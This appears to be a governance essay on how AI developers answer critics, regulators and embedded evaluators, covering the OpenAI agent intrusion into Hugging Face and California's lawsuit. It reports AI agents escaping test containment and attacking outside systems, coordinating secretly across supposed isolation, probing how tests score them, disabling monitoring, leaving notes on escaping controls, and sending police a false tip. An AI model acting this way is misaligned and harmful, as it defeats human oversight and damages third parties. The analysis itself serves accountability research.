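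| Transluce | Models, safety documents and researchers | Only those that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not spelled out |

In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. Control over interviews is probably the most serious restriction, because managers may be least likely to choose an employee who thinks a safeguard has failed. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR.

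Goodfire, by contrast, will use its tools to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. This could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to a supplier's work than an inspector's, and Goodfire would be a poor judge of problems it had helped to fix.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and the fact that it hired them voluntarily, but concluded that the agreements fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz hopes that this first phase will lead to something better. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, was harsher, but both agree that OpenAI has not yet delivered what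 Altman promised.

Even so, OpenAI had increased the time it gives outsiders. Those who investigated the Hugging Face attack got six days on site over three visits, while Apollo will have four months.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in mid-September, before Anthropic published its terms, that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to step aside. He also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

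Anthropic's rules partly meet his first objection. Version 3.0 bars people from serving as outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports if they or their managers have a financial interest in the company, or a partner, relative or housemate there. The rule doesn't cover ordinary friendships, which are much more common in a small field and can make people just as reluctant to embarrass each other.

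Evaluators can also depend on Anthropic in subtler ways, through money and access. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. This still allows a fee, as long as the evaluator could survive without it. But even an unpaid evaluator needs access, because an organisation that studies frontier models can't do much if developers stop letting it in. The best protection would be funding and access that Anthropic couldn't withdraw after a critical report.

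The hardest objection to answer is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a regulator's power comes from the law. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. In the role Amodei defines, evaluators verify, report and help assess, but they cannot stop a release. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that decision, and the board and an oversight trust join them when Anthropic justifies a risk by pointing to its rivals.

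Gyges goes too far in calling METR's presence meaningless. Six people who can read internal logs and publish what they find could catch failures that comparing public documents would not reveal. Anthropic, its customers and the authorities would then decide how to respond.

### Cheap steps, shared steps and costly ones

The two halves of this case fit commercial incentive well. Anthropic gave up the promise that could have handed its rivals months of progress, and offered a form of scrutiny that delays nothing. Suppose that hosting each of the six evaluators costs it $2 million a year in security, equipment and staff time, or $12 million in total. If a company with sales of $500 million a week lost a tenth of them during a four-week pause, it would forgo $200 million, before counting any customers who never came back. (The figures are invented, but the gap would survive large errors in them.)

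Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices because recruits, customers and journalists ask for them. He says he tells new hires to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. This pressure can spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it isn't much help with those that require a lot. Rivals presumably wouldn't copy a pause because they would gain ground by declining to, whereas they give up little by copying a hotline or an evaluator programme.

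Amodei's proposals for legislation would also apply to all developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that by June he wanted mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. In November he added speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. So he accepts that someone should be able to stop a release, including one of Anthropic's, if the same authority covers everyone. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes broad federal preemption of state laws, whereas OpenAI wanted Congress to override the states on frontier safety. Amodei's position leaves Anthropic exposed to more rules than it might otherwise face.

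The best evidence of agreement is that by November Anthropic had given METR more access than OpenAI had. Altman's pledge had already removed any advantage in merely having evaluators. Anthropic also accepted that METR could publish an embarrassing report while the company was preparing to sell shares. Concern for its reputation could still explain this, since investors may pay more for a company that seems to have nothing to hide, and Anthropic could expect METR's early reports to be favourable. A harsh report would be a better test of the two explanations, especially if Anthropic then left METR's access unchanged and held back a model while OpenAI released a competing one.

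## How four companies answered for agents that broke into outside systems

METR had already embarrassed OpenAI by the time its staff moved into Anthropic. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. OpenAI let METR read its logs, and METR reported that hundreds of agents had taken part. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI obstructed his investigation of the attack.

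Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups sued those three companies, Google and Musk's SpaceX. But the incidents listed at the start of their complaint all involve OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so they show much less about Google.

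OpenAI and Anthropic have given the fullest accounts:

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | During tests going back to April |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| When the company knew | 20 July | By 30 July |
| When it told those affected | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Unclear |
| How the public learned | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI its own role on 21 July | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
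| What the company blamed | Very capable agents and inadequate safeguards | Misconfigured tests |
| What it changed | Stricter isolation of tests, more monitoring, two pauses in training, a disclosure framework | Halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks |

Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure on 31 July, and Anthropic described its pauses in a post a month later. If its first intrusion happened in April, the public did not learn of it for at least 13 weeks. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. The company's first review had either missed that case or taken place too early to catch it.

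Anthropic blamed its own mistakes in setting up tests, while the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That may be true, but it makes the attack sound more like a discovery about AI than a failure at OpenAI. OpenAI also admitted, according to NPR, that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

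### A week without noticing

The attack lasted about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) gives the complaint's figures of about 700 agents and 17,600 hostile actions, or roughly five a minute. OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

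OpenAI announced its role the next day. That speed is weak evidence of candour, because the FBI already had the case and someone else might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI. A company worried about its reputation would rather confess than have a victim or an investigator expose it. Its lawyers would probably agree, since hiding the attack could have created a second legal problem.

### What METR and Redwood could see

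On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research published their own findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR also corrected the public account of the agents' motive. Earlier that month, fifteen state attorneys general had written that the agents wanted to steal an answer key and cheat on their test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. This doesn't excuse the break-in, but it matters for preventing another, because hiding the answer key would not have removed the main motive.

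The outside investigators spent six days on site. If they worked eight hours a day, they would have had to read nearly 1,500 messages an hour to get through them all, so they must have relied on software, samples or work done elsewhere. That is normal for an investigation of this size, but it means they could have missed something important in the messages they didn't read.

OpenAI also had a good deal of control over the exercise. It decided whom to admit, and the dispute over its dismissed researchers later revealed that its staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Even so, METR did not gloss over problems. It reported that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been talking to each other, which a company that wanted only reassurance would probably not have welcomed.

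The larger limitation of METR's report is its subject. METR called it a "brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration", but Bonta wants to know what people at OpenAI knew before the attack and what they did about it. Even a perfect account of the agents' messages would answer only part of that.

### The Australian health portal

According to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The press reported the intrusion on 23 September, 85 to 114 days later, depending on when in June it happened.

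OpenAI has said that it notified affected organisations, but its statement, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), gives no dates. OpenAI may have taken most of the summer to find the intrusion, which would be a failure of monitoring. Or it may have found the intrusion earlier and decided to delay telling the Australian government, possibly out of concern about lawsuits or bad press.

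California's attorney general writes that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face, which suggests that slow detection explains at least part of the delay. This failure was serious because, if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion in June, it would have known before July that its agents could get out of a test and into someone else's system.

### The September framework

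OpenAI published its disclosure framework on 16 September. It told the Associated Press that the framework was a way to identify when agents act against the company's instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The news about Australia came a week later. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the US Census Bureau and the SEC.

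In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This is better evidence of openness than the July announcement. Hugging Face could disclose the attack on it, but outsiders might never have learned about the weakness in OpenAI's own monitoring if OpenAI had kept quiet.

The framework did not produce a complete public list, however. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reports is more than it had disclosed publicly. Without the list, outsiders can't tell whether the cases OpenAI left out were trivial or embarrassing. Leaving some out may be reasonable, for example when an agent opens the wrong website for a second.

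### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 25 September it announced a much broader pause, covering the training and testing of its most capable models and their use with software tools. Press Trust of India traced the second pause to an agent that had got around a network restriction five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to the summer's incidents on US government sites.

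The second pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Six days is enough to finish a safeguard already in progress, but probably not to design and test a new one. OpenAI may have had most of the work ready or set itself an easy condition.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI policy executive, told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not made enough progress on alignment. He said the decision showed that OpenAI was "not racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

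Duff Gordon has a reasonable case. Cancelling a planned release is a bigger step than publishing a framework, and it is a change in practice that outsiders can observe. But OpenAI could have cancelled for commercial or legal reasons without accepting its critics' view. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and few businesses would want to buy an agent that exceeds its permissions. Releasing it after July would also have been legally dangerous, since OpenAI could no longer claim that such behaviour was a surprise.

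### Did the pauses cost anything?

OpenAI has said that tighter security was costly and slowed its research, but it has not published a figure for either pause. Despite the first pause, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the large training run resumed.

A training pause affects sales only if it delays a later model, and outsiders don't know when that model would otherwise have come out. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each new OpenAI model brings in $50 million a week more than the one it replaces. A six-day pause that delays the next model by six days would then cost about $43 million in sales. Shelving a finished model and taking ten weeks to replace it would cost $500 million. Even the larger loss might not show up in the company's accounts if sales were growing quickly.

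The pauses could also have cost less than this. OpenAI may have used the idle computers to serve customers, or spent the six days on work that didn't need its most capable models. Its release schedules from before and after each pause would show how much time it lost, and its sales team would know whether any customers had left over the delay. Without that information, the pauses are only modest evidence that OpenAI will give up money for safety. The shelved model is probably stronger evidence, because the company had set a release date for it.

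Anthropic's pause of several weeks raises the same question. Anthropic also hasn't said publicly how much the pause cost, and it kept releasing models in September.

### Fifteen states ask for records

Legal pressure on OpenAI began soon after its July announcement. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues wrote in a letter to Sam Altman dated 3 August that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" to their states.

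They made three demands:

- that OpenAI preserve eleven categories of records about the attack, earlier intrusions, its testing and any warnings from staff;
- that it not punish staff for protected whistleblowing or for reporting harmful activity;
- that it stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely.

The attorneys general couldn't use a letter to order OpenAI to stop its tests, but they warned that a court could penalise it if it failed to keep the records. They also asked it to preserve everything about any previous unauthorised intrusion by its models, so OpenAI knew from early August that investigators were interested in more than Hugging Face. About two months later, it dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the attack. This was bound to attract attention from the attorneys general, who had asked OpenAI to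 protect whistleblowers.

California Attorney General Bonta went further, opening a formal investigation in September and serving OpenAI on 30 September with a subpoena that covered its cybersecurity incidents and risks more broadly. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), also invited anyone with information to come forward, which gave current and former employees a way to report what they knew without going through the company.

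In OpenAI's first response, spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company looked forward to giving Bonta's office information about the incident and the steps it had taken. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena.

### What California alleges

Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a whole community. No court has ruled on either claim. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covers his 22 November newsletter, which repeated the accusations but announced no new filing.

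In its allegation about safeguards, California claims that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. This is an allegation of decoupling, a gap between a company's formal policy and its practice. If it is true, OpenAI's promise reassured customers and officials but had little effect on the tests where monitoring mattered most.

Bonta also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while it tests them. But testers have to switch off a model's refusals to measure how well it can hack. Doing so makes containment during the test much more important, and California has a stronger argument when it says that OpenAI's containment was "flawed and exploitable".

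In much of its complaint, California says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The company allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents to outsiders in general terms. The state's description of what it received mentions no internal emails or logs. Myrow reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times.

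IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported the more than 80 losses of control, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" makes it sound as if there had been 79 others like it. OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe. California cites the Australian portal case in response, but that case can be serious without being as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

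The total of eighty losses of control is also hard to interpret without the number of tests. Eighty in a thousand tests would suggest that OpenAI often failed to contain its agents, while eighty in ten million would suggest that such failures were rare. Rare failures can still do great harm, but they call for different remedies. The public would learn far more from the number of tests and a list of each case's date, target and duration than from the total alone.

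### What California could win

The state wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, return money it obtained unfairly and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants a court order changing how the company works. If a court found 80 violations, one for each loss of control, the penalties for the two named defendants would total $400,000. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. The total would be far larger if the court instead counted a violation for each misled customer.

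Having to give up profits could in theory be expensive for OpenAI, but testing an unreleased model earns nothing directly. California would have to connect the profits to something else, such as sales to customers who had trusted OpenAI's promises about safety.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account would help even if California lost. Myrow cautions that a settlement could keep it from coming out, and OpenAI has a strong incentive to settle if its internal messages are more damaging than its public reports.

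### Was OpenAI singled out?

Pusateri answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem all the leading developers have found, NPR reported. He listed what OpenAI had done since July, including its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its new disclosure framework.

He is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations before August. The groups that sued on 12 November also cite press reports from October that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that another had got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so Bonta could presumably have sued both.

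TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. In January he had opened an investigation into sexual images that people made with xAI's Grok. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry.

There were also ordinary reasons to start with OpenAI. Its agents had carried out the largest known attack, another company had discovered it, and the state says OpenAI then refused to answer questions. Suing only OpenAI would be easy to justify if Anthropic had fully answered similar questions, but OpenAI's complaint would be much stronger if Bonta had never asked Anthropic for the same records.

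California also had a financial reason not to sue. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general looking for an easy target would probably not choose one of the companies contributing to that surplus, but an ambitious one might, since the case also brings him national attention.

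OpenAI's reply does not address California's main accusation, which is that the company saw warning signs, tested dangerous models anyway and misled the public about its safeguards. Those allegations could be true even if other developers' agents also misbehave.

### Open with METR, guarded with the state

OpenAI let METR read its logs but then, if Bonta is right, sent him blog posts. The obvious explanation is liability exposure. METR can publish criticism, but unlike Bonta, it can't seek fines or a court order changing how OpenAI trains models.

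The difference between what METR and Bonta wanted to see may matter even more. METR studied an attack that the whole industry already knew about, so its report added detail to a case that OpenAI could not deny. Bonta asked for every incident, and each one not already known could bring OpenAI a new victim, a new claim and another email warning a manager. A company that wanted to limit its legal risk would explain the well-known incident at length and say as little as possible about the others.

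OpenAI told the attorney general's office that there had been 80 incidents, and that number became the most widely reported figure in the lawsuit against the company. Bonta also used OpenAI's October disclosure about agents that could disable monitoring. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that every further answer would end up in the next filing. But disclosing the number also slightly weakens the accusation of stonewalling, since a company determined to hide everything would have withheld it.

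OpenAI's briefings fit the same explanation, since a briefing lets a company choose what to emphasise and leaves fewer documents behind. But a briefing may also be the quickest way to explain a complicated attack to lawyers, so the briefings alone don't prove that OpenAI was evasive.

Confidentiality could explain the contrast just as well. OpenAI can bind an evaluator to secrecy and vet what it publishes, as it did with METR in June. Records it gives to a prosecutor may later become exhibits in open court. Logs of a successful attack could also help criminals repeat it, and OpenAI has model designs that its competitors would want to see.

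To protect such material without withholding it, OpenAI could have offered to let the state's experts read the logs on its premises, as METR's investigators did, or asked for an agreement limiting how the state could use them. If it made such an offer and Bonta refused, the confidentiality explanation would be much more convincing. Liability would be the better explanation if Bonta offered those protections and OpenAI still refused to share the logs.

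The redactions could also help show OpenAI's motives. Blacking out passwords, software flaws and model designs would suggest concern for security, while blacking out dates, managers' names and warnings from staff would suggest that the company was protecting itself. A judge could compare the redacted copies with the originals in private, without putting any secrets at risk.

OpenAI may simply have been slow. Large companies often need months to collect records and remove legally privileged material, and Bonta gave it less than seven weeks. This excuse is more plausible for internal emails than for a list of incidents, because OpenAI had apparently counted more than 80 incidents and had known since August that officials wanted the records kept.

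### Could OpenAI have caught the attack sooner?

OpenAI seems to have failed to notice what its own agents were doing partly because of technical limits. The fifteen attorneys general cite a Reuters report in which people familiar with the company's training said it often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The 17,600 hostile actions also averaged only about 25 per participating agent, so a monitor that checked one agent at a time could easily have missed the pattern.

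The problem may be getting harder. In November, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI published research finding that models are harder to supervise as they become more capable. Intrusions by Anthropic's agents also seem to have gone unreported for weeks or months, so it is less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI could have made different choices. The attorneys general cite reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that one agent had left notes on how to escape the company's controls. A company needs no scientific advance to reconnect a monitor, follow a monitoring plan it has already published, or listen to researchers who say which kinds of monitoring are important.

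Commercial incentives explain those choices better than a lack of ability. More monitoring takes staff and computing power away from the next model, and a company running many tests quickly can always slow down until its employees catch up. OpenAI's response supports this view. Within weeks of the attack, it promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls and significantly more spending on monitoring, most of which it could have started before July.

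Liability can also lead a company to disclose more. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs, who quote an amended share registration filed on 10 November, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies selling shares to the public can face lawsuits from investors if they leave out a serious risk, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include this warning. Two days later, its critics cited it against the company in court.

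## Which evidence could tell the explanations apart

Anthropic may have warned investors about a catastrophic AI incident because its lawyers feared a lawsuit, because its leaders think such an incident is possible, or both. The warning would read the same in each case, so researchers need a comparison to separate the motives, such as a company that faced similar critics without the legal threat, or Anthropic before the threat began.

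### Why case histories fall short

Developers tend to face several pressures at once. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, while state attorneys general and METR were examining the Hugging Face attack. If a developer tightened its security that month, the timing would be consistent with fear of fines, concern about bad press, or genuine learning.

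Famous cases are also a poor sample, because quiet fixes rarely make headlines. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose critics raise 200 faults in a year and 15 make the news. Companies resist in 12 of those 15 cases, but in only 37 of the other 185. Someone who studied only the 15 news stories would conclude that companies resist 80% of the time, when the true figure is about 25%. Four of the seven cases here centre on OpenAI, so a reader could also mistake one legal department's habits for an industry-wide pattern.

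Companies also choose how to explain themselves, so an explanation deserves more weight when it makes the company look worse, as when Anthropic gave "heightened competition" as a reason for dropping its pause pledge.

### Companies named in an audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) compared companies named in an earlier audit with companies that audit had not covered. The earlier audit, Gender Shades, found that software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. It named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. In August 2018 the researchers retested the three companies' products and ran the same test on products from Amazon and Kairos, the comparison group.

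| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 points |
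| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 points |

The auditors sent the three companies their results privately before publishing them. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and the other two took about 190 days. All three improved most on darker-skinned women, the group they had done worst on.

The main weakness is the lack of earlier results for Amazon and Kairos. They could have improved just as much as the named companies from an even worse start, though their 2018 results look a lot like the named companies' results from before the audit. There were only five companies, and they were not assigned to the two groups at random. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so the audit had affected it to some extent. If the publicity led Kairos to improve, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

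Even a perfect version of this study couldn't establish the companies' motive. Fixing the errors made the products more accurate overall, so a company that cared only about sales also had reason to do it. The results do count against the explanation that the companies lacked the technical ability for long, because they halved or nearly closed the error gap within months.

A watchdog could apply the same method to AI governance by recording whether ten developers publish a system card on launch day, publicly naming half of them, and checking all ten again a year later. But critics should expect slower results than the auditors got, because better monitoring or a delayed release brings a developer less obvious commercial benefit than a more accurate product. Outsiders also can't test a company's internal monitoring this way.

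### Companies with poor ratings

*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examines several hundred firms rated by KLD Research & Analytics, which advised investors on which companies were socially responsible. KLD had expanded its coverage, so many firms received their first environmental rating for reasons unrelated to their recent conduct. The researchers compared the toxic emissions of poorly rated firms with those of firms that had better ratings or none.

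The poorly rated firms improved more. The difference came largely from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that had cheap ways to improve. The finding about cheap improvements fits the decision rule from the first section, but the finding about regulation is harder to interpret. A bad rating may worry a firm more when a regulator might notice it, but firms in regulated industries also tend to have staff who already measure emissions, which makes improvement easier.

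KLD didn't assign poor ratings at random either. A firm rated poorly after an unusually dirty year would probably have had a cleaner one next, even without the rating. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel also found, in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, that KLD's environmental "concerns" summarised past pollution fairly well, but its "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or legal violations.

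Unrated firms may also be a poor comparison group. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) examined whether a firm's emissions depend on how many of its peers have ratings as well as on its own rating. AI developers watch each other closely, so a grade for one could easily change what another does.

A good rating can lead a company to do less of what earned it. BYU Marriott (2022) describes research on 379 firms from the 1990s, which cut their charitable giving by about 25% right after KLD rated their philanthropy highly. The researchers think this happened because business philanthropy was controversial at the time and some firms did not welcome the praise. An AI developer might react similarly if its investors took a high safety grade as a sign of slow releases. This is speculation, but it is a reason to track companies with high scores too.

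Chatterji and Toffel judged firms by their emissions rather than their next KLD rating. Researchers who study AI scorecards should likewise measure what companies do rather than their next grade, because a company can raise its AI Safety Index grade by answering the survey. They could measure the number of days between a model's launch and the release of its system card, or the share of models that outsiders tested before release. The index covers only nine companies, though, so no statistical method will make the results as precise as those from a study of several hundred firms.

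### Before and after a legal duty

In *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2011) asked which organisations improve once the law requires them to disclose information. AI researchers can ask the same question around three recent or approaching dates. If liability drives a change, the change should appear when the duty or the penalty starts, and only where the law applies.

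California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Some companies prepared early (xAI revised its framework two days before), so the "before" period should end in September 2025, when the governor signed the law. Companies below the law's $500 million revenue threshold can serve as a rough comparison group. In an invented example, large developers publish a card on launch day for 60% of models before the law and 90% after, while smaller ones go from 30% to 50%. Because smaller developers improved by 20 points, 20 of the large developers' 30 points might have come without the law, leaving 10 that could be attributed to it. A real study would also have to allow for small companies copying large ones.

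One before-and-after comparison already exists. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces how seven developers changed the commitments in their safety frameworks. It counts a change as silent if the company's own account of the revision didn't let a reader identify the change and tell which direction it went. Across the eight revisions that came with an account, 64% of the material changes were silent, or 30% if a vague mention of that type of commitment counts as disclosure.

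SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Silence did not fall after the law took effect. It was 60% across three earlier revisions and 67% across five later ones. The two groups don't contain all the same companies, however. Of the two companies that appear in both, silence fell from 75% to 48% at Google DeepMind and rose from 56% to 67% at Anthropic.

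This fits the liability explanation slightly better than the agreement explanation. A company that wants only to obey the law can explain in general terms why it revised a policy, while one that agreed readers should be able to follow its promises would list what it changed. But evidence from two companies that moved in opposite directions can't settle much. Zhu also relied on language models to check the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently.

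The European Union has required developers to document their general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for failing to do so until August 2026 (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). A developer that filled gaps in its documents only as August 2026 approached was probably worried about fines. One that had complied fully in 2025 may have agreed with the rule or wanted to please a future regulator.

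The Hugging Face attack came three weeks before the fines, so the comparison is not valid for anything to do with security. Researchers should look instead at duties the attack did not affect, such as publishing a summary of a model's training data.

Those summaries can also be compared with the ones developers publish under AB 2013, California's law on training-data disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the EU's penalty for breaking its transparency rules, up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, with California's, up to $2,500 per violation under its Unfair Competition Law. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, which equals the maximum penalty for 240,000 Californian violations. If a developer's European summary is much fuller than its Californian one, liability is a likely reason. The EU's template could also make the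 European summary longer, so a researcher should check whether that summary grew after August 2026 under the same template.

Counting how often companies mention a law is a poor way to measure how they respond to it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million repository descriptions, a million discussions and over 70 million records of edits on Hugging Face. Only about 1,500 of these items referred to the AI Act, and the descriptions that did mostly made claims about compliance or about who was responsible for it. A developer that improved its documents without naming the law would not be counted. The data also end a month after the fines became possible.

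New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), it requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days. Researchers can record how quickly companies report under SB 53 and publish their predictions before the New York law takes effect. If a company already reports within three days, the new law can't fully explain its speed. If its reporting time drops from two weeks to three days in January, liability is the obvious explanation.

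### The same fault, with and without legal force

METR and California asked OpenAI for different things, so its responses to them are an imperfect comparison. A better one would involve two complaints about similar faults at the same company, with similar press coverage but a regulator behind only one of them. Liability would be the better explanation if the company fixed only the fault the regulator raised, and reputation would be the better explanation if it fixed both at about the same speed.

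Most such pairs are weak evidence because regulators choose their cases. They prefer serious faults with good evidence, which a company might have fixed no matter who raised them. A watchdog could avoid this problem by collecting 20 minor faults, such as missing test dates in system cards, and drawing lots to decide which ten to report to a regulator and which ten only to publicise. Serious faults should stay out of the draw, because nobody should delay reporting a danger for an experiment.

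Twenty faults would probably be too few. If companies fixed seven of the ten reported faults and three of the ten publicised ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. With 40 faults and the same rates, that probability falls below 3%. Both figures assume the faults are independent, which is doubtful when one team at one company handles several of them.

### What companies ask for in private

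Researchers can compare a company's public and private positions on any bill, as suggested for OpenAI's SB 53 proposal. They can record the company's position on each clause in press statements, letters to committees and suggested edits. If the company publicly supports a clause but privately asks to weaken it, that suggests reputation is the motive. If its requests mainly spare its own products and burden its rivals, commercial incentive is more likely.

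Lobbying records can miss a developer's real request, because its lobbyists can make it by phone or a trade association can make it for them. An inconsistent paper trail is therefore stronger evidence of reputation management than a consistent one is of agreement with the critique.

### Whether the change lasts

It is easier to check whether a change lasts, and this helps distinguish a developer that was protecting its reputation from one that agreed with the critique. A researcher could check whether the developer still follows the practice six, twelve and twenty-four months after the last major news story.

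A researcher has to read the whole policy each time, because companies' announcements leave out many of the changes. Zhu found that 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced a threshold that mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress with one about "historical rates", while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. This pattern doesn't prove that companies hide bad news, since the people who write the announcements may simply care more about the new tools they have built. But anyone who relies on those announcements will think that commitments last longer than they do.

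This test is harder to interpret while the law requires the practice. If Congress overrode SB 53, as OpenAI has proposed for frontier safety, researchers could see which companies kept publishing their frameworks. A company that stopped would have been publishing because the law required it. One that continued might agree with the rule, or might find it easier to keep a process it had already paid for. Continuing an expensive practice would be stronger evidence of agreement than continuing a cheap one.

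### What internal documents can add

Tobacco companies are the standard precedent. In 1994 the chief executives of seven American cigarette makers told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. But the general counsel of one of those companies, Brown & Williamson, had written that it was addictive in a 1963 memo that later leaked. Minnesota's lawsuit, settled in 1998, forced the companies to open millions of pages to the public, and these showed that the industry's public doubts did not come from ignorance.

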